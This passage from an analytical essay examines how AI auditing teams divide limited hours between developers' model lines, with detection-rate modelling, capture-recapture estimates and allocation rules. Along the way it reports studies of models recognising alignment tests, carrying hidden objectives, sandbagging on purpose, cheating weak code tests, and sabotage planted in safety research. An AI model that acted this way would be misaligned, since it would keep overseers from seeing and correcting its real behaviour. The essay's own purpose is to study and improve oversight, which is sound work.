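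A tool designed around one company's models can produce more false alarms when used on another's. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI's automatic grader often marked a response as unsafe when a model steered a request in a harmless direction instead of refusing outright. When a landlord asked how to disguise discrimination against tenants, Claude Opus 4 explained how to screen applicants lawfully, and the grader counted this as a failure. The grader made such errors with every model, but more often with the two Claude models. After a manual review, OpenAI concluded that these errors accounted for most of the apparent gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models on that test.

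Automated systems can produce far more suspicious results than people can read. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, of which people read about 50. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flags first, so the unread transcripts still get some scrutiny. These figures are for monitoring, but the amount people can read limits auditing in a similar way.

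When searching is fast but confirmation is slow, the coupling between two model lines gets stronger, as in the earlier example of faster search software. Automated auditors weaken this coupling only if they can also rule out most false alarms, or if the team hires more people to check their findings. Faster confirmation could then leave the developers' engineers with more faults to fix.

### Do discoveries bring more auditors?

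Discoveries in one line can produce apparent competition among failures only if some of the extra auditing they prompt reaches other lines. If B hires five testers who work only on B's models, A gains nothing beyond whatever knowledge carries over. Even a shared team has to grow past its break-even size to produce the effect.

The incidents of 2026 produced demands for more testing and defence. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, the company's chief executive called for $100 million of computing power to help build cyber defences. That would be ten times the annual budget of the US government's testing centre, but it was only a demand, and the computing power was for defence rather than for auditing models. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reports that in June Josh Gottheimer,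 a Democratic congressman, said he was preparing a bill to require testing of the most advanced models. Such a law could create steady work for auditors, but the bill was still in preparation and did not fund any.

According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, and planned an outside assessment by METR and Redwood Research. If auditors are the predators, this looks more like predators gathering in one place than an increase in their number. Three researchers spent six days on the investigation at OpenAI's offices, and they could not spend those 18 tester-days on any other developer's models.

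Another company's failure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. This review was also extra auditing, so something like a numerical response did occur briefly. But the UK institute responded to its own incident by pausing its riskiest tests, and staff were leaving the US centre. There is no clear evidence that a failure in one developer's line has led to a lasting increase in the auditing of another's.

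It may be too early to expect an increase in auditors. A new auditing firm needs funding, staff and developers' trust, and Google's higher bounties brought in few new researchers even though the money was already available. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called for rapid growth in auditing and for auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible.

Automation could make the response much faster. A team with enough computing power could run a thousand copies of an AI auditor on the day of an alarming discovery, then move them to another model line the next day. But the number of people who can judge the results would not grow as quickly.

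### When every line gets the same tests

If one team uses the same tests on every model line, it may also miss the same failures in every line. Sheshadri and colleagues found an example when they gave their AI agent summaries of conversations that Petri had produced from its standard scenarios. With the summaries, the agent identified models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it identified an implanted concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 when it relied on chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that Petri's scenarios concentrated on opportunities for serious sabotage. They used the first version of Petri, and the second covers more subjects.

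Models can also learn to recognise a familiar style of test. When Apollo Research checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly to avoid restrictions, the model still answered correctly, but in 52% of cases its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test. If models from several developers recognise the same test and behave well because of it, the auditors may wrongly clear all of them. Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic and filtered out implausible behaviour by the simulated users, which together reduced such awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. However, some models then overlooked the temptations in the scenarios.

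A shared tester's own mistakes can also affect several clients. All six runs that Anthropic found involved Irregular, which has also tested OpenAI's models. Dubach reports that OpenAI had its own incidents involving Irregular and the UK institute, though OpenAI described these as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

Using several teams should help, but only if they work differently. Suppose each of two teams misses 40% of failures. Together they miss 16% if their misses are independent, but still 40% if they run identical tests and always get the same results. Anthropic and the UK institute both use Petri and Inspect, so their misses are unlikely to be fully independent.

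*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, reports that three of the four teams in the earlier exercise found the model's hidden objective. A developer that had hired only the team that missed it might have thought the model was safe. But three teams spent time finding the same thing, and some of those hours might have been more useful on another model.

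The Frontier Model Forum sees value in outsiders who choose their own methods instead of repeating the developer's tests. A single team can get some of the same benefit by changing its tests between model lines, but it would save fewer hours and its results would be harder to compare.

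## How could the coupling be measured, and how should auditors' hours be divided?

The best test would be an experiment in which researchers plant known failures in a model, randomly assign some of its auditors a demanding second job, and compare how many planted failures each group finds. Published exercises with planted flaws suggest that this is practical, though none varied the auditors' other work. When dividing hours between model lines, a team that tries to find as many failures as possible will neglect the line that has fewer, but setting aside hours for that line can leave the total found almost unchanged.

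### Why counting reports is not enough

Suppose a team reports six failures in A's new model. The model may have had 10 failures, of which the team found 60%, or 20, of which it found 30%. If the team reported nine failures in A's previous model, A may have improved, or the team may have spent more of its time on B.

Managers of software inspections have the same problem. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, describe the practice of comparing the number of defects found in a document with the historical average. An unusually high number suggests a poor document, and an unusually low one suggests a poor inspection. But a good document also yields few defects, and a careless inspection of a bad document can yield a normal number. Requiring inspectors to find a minimum number doesn't solve this, because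 they may stop when they reach it.

A clean result is stronger evidence when auditors have run more checks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether a company's staff still understand the work that AI does for them. If a quarter of such checks would turn up a failure, 17 checks have a 99% chance of exposing at least one. If only one in 20 would, the same chance requires 90 checks. A team that runs 17 checks on A's line and finds nothing therefore has good evidence against common failures but not against rare ones.

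To detect suppression, researchers need to know how many failures there were to find, or at least have a good estimate.

### Planting failures in a test model

Researchers could train a model to have ten known failures and ask several teams to audit it by a deadline. Each team would also receive a second model, presented as another developer's, which would be randomly chosen to be either nearly flawless or full of faults that take a long time to confirm. Every team would have the same total hours and choose how to divide them between the two models, because setting the division in advance would largely determine the result. The researchers would then compare the share of planted failures found in the first model by teams with the nearly flawless second model and teams with the faulty one.

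A third group with no second model would separate the two effects in the weekly detection model, B's presence and B's failures.

How many planted failures would this take? Suppose teams with the light second job find 60% of them and teams with the heavy one find 45%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% risk of seeing one where none exists. The standard formula for the number needed in each group is:

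n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% targets. With rates of 0.60 and 0.45, n is about 170, or 17 audits of a model with ten planted failures.

This assumes that each find is independent of the others, which is unlikely because a skilled team will find most of the failures and a weak team will find few. The number needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of planted failures per audit and ρ measures how similar a team's results are from one failure to the next. ρ is 0 if finding one failure has no bearing on finding another, and 1 if each team finds all of them or none.

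| ρ | Planted failures per group | Audits per group, with ten failures each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 | 17 |
| 0.05 | 247 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 323 | 33 |
| 0.2 | 476 | 48 |

If ρ is 0.1, tripling the number of failures planted in each model to 30 reduces the audits needed per group only from 33 to 23. Planting more failures may also change how auditors behave. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested how well language models find security flaws in code. In C files, Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of flaws when each file had one, but only 46% when each had nine. The models tended to stop after finding a few. Both groups of auditors would face the same number of planted failures, so the comparison would still be fair, but detection rates might be lower than in a model with fewer failures.

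Planted failures can also be unrealistic. Briand and colleagues cite the objection that defects planted in software are much easier to find than natural ones. Failures that are too easy to find would hide any effect, because even a distracted team would find them all. For example, the human auditor who correctly classified all five models for Treutlein and colleagues might have done so even with other work to do.

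Very hard failures are also a problem. If undistracted teams find only 17% of them, detecting a drop of a quarter requires about 1,070 planted failures per group instead of 170. A pilot study could help researchers choose failures that auditors find about half the time.

### What auditing games have shown

Auditing games, in which one group plants flaws and another tries to find them, already provide most of what the experiment needs. In a 2025 game, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. This showed that people can do the task, but four teams are far too few to measure a moderate drop in performance.

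A later game shows how many hours a larger test could take. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained five models, some of which deliberately performed worse than they could on certain tests. A team of auditors spent up to 160 person-hours on the five models and classified only one correctly. The team wrongly flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two that were underperforming on purpose. With up to 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

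Taylor and colleagues point out that one team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate detection rates. At 32 person-hours per model, 170 models would take 5,440 hours per group, or roughly three years for one person. The false accusations are also a reason to include harmless models in any experiment. A busy team might find fewer real flaws, make more false accusations, or both.

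In the same year, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* called it "near-impossible" to recruit enough expert auditors for statistically meaningful results. People also can't play the same game twice, because they already know the answer.

Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, got much further by making each audit short. A researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions with 33 planted flaws. Twenty-five auditors completed 104 audits, spending 90 minutes on each. They received projects at random, except that nobody audited two versions of the same experiment. They had AI assistance and could rerun the experiments.

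Several people examined each project, so the auditors had 155 chances to spot a planted flaw. They fully identified the flaw in 27 cases (17%) and partly identified it in 14. The human auditors as a group completely missed 16 of the 33 flaws. Auditors who found one serious flaw in a project did not necessarily find the others.

All that is missing is a second job assigned at random. At the same rate, 170 chances would take about 60 audits of sabotaged projects per group, or 90 hours of auditors' time. But the figure of 170 is based on detection rates of 60% and 45%. At the 17% that these auditors achieved, the experiment would need about 380 such audits and 570 hours per group, before allowing for clustering. If the flaws were easier to find, it would need far fewer audits and hours.

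Automated auditors make it easy to run many investigations. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 896 with their AI agent for each tool they tested. Each investigation ended after the agent had written 25,000 tokens, or small chunks of text. Researchers could give the agent two models, let it divide that allowance between them, and vary the number of flaws in the second. They could also test the same models in both groups, so that differences in difficulty wouldn't affect the comparison.

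Such an experiment could be done soon, but it would show only how AI agents divide their effort, and agents don't get tired or worry about upsetting a client. A more realistic version would distract the people who check the agents' findings. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one agent discovered seven of ten planted behaviours by producing many suspicious conversations that a person then had to review. Researchers could give some reviewers a second pile of conversations from another model and see whether they missed more in the first pile than reviewers who had only one.

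### Waiting for another developer's release

An experiment with invented clients can't fully reproduce a real audit, in which managers make promises and developers complain. Researchers could instead compare audits of A's line before and after an unrelated developer's release falls in the same weeks. Accounting researchers similarly used lawsuits at one client to study errors at others.

A useful measure would be the share of A's known failures, counted a year after launch, that the team found before launch. Suppose this share is 60% when the team isn't auditing B and 45% when it is. Over the same periods, the share found by another team, which never works on B, falls from 60% to 57% on a third developer's line. That three-point drop presumably reflects something that affected everyone, so subtracting it from the first team's 15-point drop leaves an estimated effect of 12 points from auditing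 B.

The release needs to be unrelated because a rival's launch might cause A to be rushed. An unexpected change of date would be especially informative. If B's launch is postponed after A's deadline is fixed, A's auditors gain time for reasons that have nothing to do with A.

The main difficulty is that the measurement also depends on failures found after launch. A very popular model attracts more scrutiny, so more of its failures are found later, and its auditors look worse than they were. There may also be too few releases. If 20 failures are eventually found in each of A's models, reaching 170 takes about nine audits in busy periods and nine in quiet ones, before allowing for clustering. A developer that released four models a year would need more than four years to release that many, and by then the models and the auditing tools would have changed.

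Researchers would therefore have to combine data from several model lines and audit teams. They would need records of who worked on which model and when, but auditors rarely publish these.

### Estimating what two teams both missed

Researchers can estimate the number of failures in a real model by having two teams audit it separately and counting the failures that both teams find. Biologists estimate animal populations similarly, by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

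If team 1 finds n₁ failures, team 2 finds n₂, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂/m

Suppose team 1 finds 12 failures and team 2 finds 10, with 6 in common. Team 1 has found 60% of the failures that team 2 found. If it also found 60% of all the failures, there are 12 / 0.6 = 20 in total. The teams have found 16 different failures between them, so an estimated 4 remain.

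The same comparison can measure coupling if team 1 works for both A and B while team 2 works only for A. Team 2's findings then serve as the planted failures. If team 1 finds 60% of them when it has no work for B and 45% when it does, testing B's line is probably taking time from testing A's.

The estimate of the total depends on independence, meaning that the second team is as likely to find a failure the first team found as any other failure. This often isn't true, because some failures are easier for everyone to find. Suppose a model has ten easy failures that each team has a 90% chance of finding and ten hard ones that each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each team finds ten, with 8.2 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 12, which suggests that the teams have missed almost nothing, when they have missed about eight.

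Teams that use the same tools make this error worse. If the teams instead divide the subjects between them, they have too few findings in common, and the formula gives too high a total. The developer also has to leave the model unchanged until both teams have finished.

Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on inspections of software documents whose defects they already knew. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. El Emam and Laitenberger were more positive about using just two inspectors. They found that a version that allows for differences in inspectors' ability led to better decisions about whether to reinspect a document than a policy of never reinspecting.

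A badly wrong estimate may look no different from a good one. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used overlaps between incomplete logs to estimate how many actions an AI agent had taken. In one simulation, actions invisible to one log were a fifth more likely to be missing from the others. The 95% intervals then contained the true number only 19% of the time, though they were barely wider than before. Theodoro explains that one can't tell from the data whether the necessary assumption holds.

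Matching records was another source of error. When Theodoro matched them by what the agent had done instead of by an exact identifier, the intervals contained the true number 89% of the time in one setting and 40% in another. Auditors' findings have no shared identifiers, so someone has to judge whether two differently worded reports describe the same fault. Treating two faults as one makes the overlap look larger and the number of missed failures look smaller.

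A second audit is worth having even if the estimate is poor. In the study by Shenoy and colleagues, combining two people's audits raised the average score from 21.9% to 33.9%, with half credit for partial identification. This assumes that someone can tell the correct suggestions from the wrong ones.

### Dividing 200 hours between two lines

Suppose a team has 200 hours before two models launch on the same day. Line 1 has 30 latent failures and line 2 has 10. After t hours on a line, the team has found this share of its failures:

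1 − exp(−0.01t)

The first 100 hours on a line uncover 63% of its failures, and the next 100 uncover 63% of what is left, so each additional hour uncovers fewer failures. Unlike the weekly detection model, this model does not account separately for confirming failures, so the lines affect each other only through the division of hours.

| Hours on line 1 | Hours on line 2 | Found in line 1 | Found in line 2 | Total found | Share of line 2's failures found |
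|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 19.0 | 6.3 | 25.3 | 63% |
| 120 | 80 | 21.0 | 5.5 | 26.5 | 55% |
| 140 | 60 | 22.6 | 4.5 | 27.1 | 45% |
| 155 | 45 | 23.6 | 3.6 | 27.3 | 36% |
| 200 | 0 | 25.9 | 0 | 25.9 | 0% |

The team finds the most failures by spending 155 hours on line 1 and 45 on line 2. It finds two more in total than with an even split, but the share of line 2's failures it finds drops from 63% to 36%. Spending all 200 hours on line 1 also finds slightly more failures than an even split.

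A team could arrive at this division without intending to neglect either line. If it always works on the line with more failures left, it spends the first 110 hours on line 1. By then 10 failures remain in each line, so it divides the last 90 hours equally. This is equivalent to switching in predators. If an earlier launch date left only 110 hours, line 2 would get none.

Under this rule, the more failures line 1 has, the smaller the share of line 2's failures the team finds. If each line had 10 failures, the team would find 63% of line 2's. If line 1 had 20, the team would find 48%, and if line 1 had 74 or more, the team would never look at line 2.

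Real teams don't know how many failures each line has, so they judge by the failures they find. If they give fewer hours to a line because they found few failures in it early on, they may find even fewer later, which makes the line look safer than it is.

The formula also assumes that an hour late in the audit is as likely as an early one to catch any given remaining failure. One person's rate of finding failures may drop much faster than this implies. Shenoy and colleagues' auditors had fully identified 22 flaws after 30 minutes and 27 after 90, so tripling the time raised the total by less than a quarter. Some of them dropped correct answers along the way. If returns fall this quickly, losing hours to another line reduces finds by less than the formula implies.

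Taken together, three auditors' reports after 30 minutes scored 39.0% on the most serious flaws, compared with 25.2% for one auditor's report after 90 minutes. Researchers made this comparison afterwards, and the auditors all knew they had 90 minutes, so it isn't a proper test of short audits. But it suggests that a manager might do better to rotate people between lines than to leave one person on each, if the clients' confidentiality rules allow it.

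### Five ways to share auditors

The table applies several rules to the same two lines. The last two rules use more hours, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

| Rule | Total hours | Failures found | Share of line 1's found | Share of line 2's found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee each line 100 hours | 200 | 25.3 | 63% | 63% |
| Pool all hours to find the most failures | 200 | 27.3 | 79% | 36% |
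| Guarantee 80 hours each and pool the rest | 200 | 26.5 | 70% | 55% |
| Count each failure in line 2 as two | 200 | 26.5 | 70% | 55% |
| Charge line 1's developer for 55 extra hours | 255 | 30.0 | 79% | 63% |
| Launch a month apart, with 200 hours for each line | 400 | 34.6 | 86% | 86% |

**Guaranteed hours** protect a line from its neighbour's failures. An 80-hour guarantee loses less than one find compared with full pooling, and raises line 2's share from 36% to 55%. The loss is small because small departures from the best division have little effect on the number of finds. It grows if a model arrives late, since the reserved hours may go unused. A contract could release them to other clients after a certain date.

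With **pooled hours**, auditors find the most failures for a given amount of work, and both developers may benefit if they take turns having the worse model. In this example, each developer would average 13.6 finds per release, compared with 12.6 under an even split. The drawback is that one model launches after auditors have found only 36% of its failures.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) shows how much targeting can improve the results of a limited number of checks. In its experiment, models were learning to write programs, and some cheated to pass a weak test. Researchers could run a stronger check on only a third of the answers that passed. When they chose which groups of answers to check first, 55% to 63% of the early checks caught a cheat, compared with 44% to 46% when they checked groups in random order. The targeted checks eliminated cheating within about ten training steps, while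 with random checks it rose to between 36% and 52% of attempts.

The targeted checks also ended up using only about half as much of the budget, because there was less cheating left to catch. But the researchers could compare many answers to similar tasks, whereas an auditing team may have only a few early findings. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* suggests that auditors can follow signs of risk, choose at random, or combine the two. Some random checks would keep auditors from ignoring a line with few known failures just because nobody had looked at it.

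**Weighting by severity** changes what the team tries to maximise. If each failure in line 2 is as harmful as two in line 1, the best division is 120 hours on line 1 and 80 on line 2. If it is as harmful as three, an even split is best. These weights are hard to set because nobody knows how serious a failure is before finding it, and a developer has reason to argue for a low rating.

Auditors could base the weights on what a model can do. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar approach to access, with basic access for a minor update and the deepest access for a model whose abilities have advanced greatly. A dangerous model with few failures would then keep its hours even if a less capable model had many failures.

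**Staggered releases** would help both lines most in this example, because each would have the whole team for a month. But one developer would have to wait, and the team would need to be free for the second month. Charnock and colleagues warn that longer evaluations can already interfere with release schedules. Someone would also have to decide who goes first. Rivals who agreed on launch dates among themselves might break competition law, so it would probably be better for the auditors or a regulator to offer the slots.

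With **fees that scale with load**, the developer with more failures pays for the extra work. In the example, 55 more hours would let the team find 79% of line 1's failures without taking any time from line 2. The fees would have to pay for spare staff in advance, because a qualified tester may not be free a week before launch.

They could also give developers a reason to dispute findings or limit access, because developers would pay for every confirmed failure. A charge set before the audit and based on the expected workload would weaken that incentive. Auditors might still go easy on their biggest customer, and Brundage and colleagues want people to explore payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. One possibility is a common fund that every developer pays into and an independent body uses to hire the auditors.
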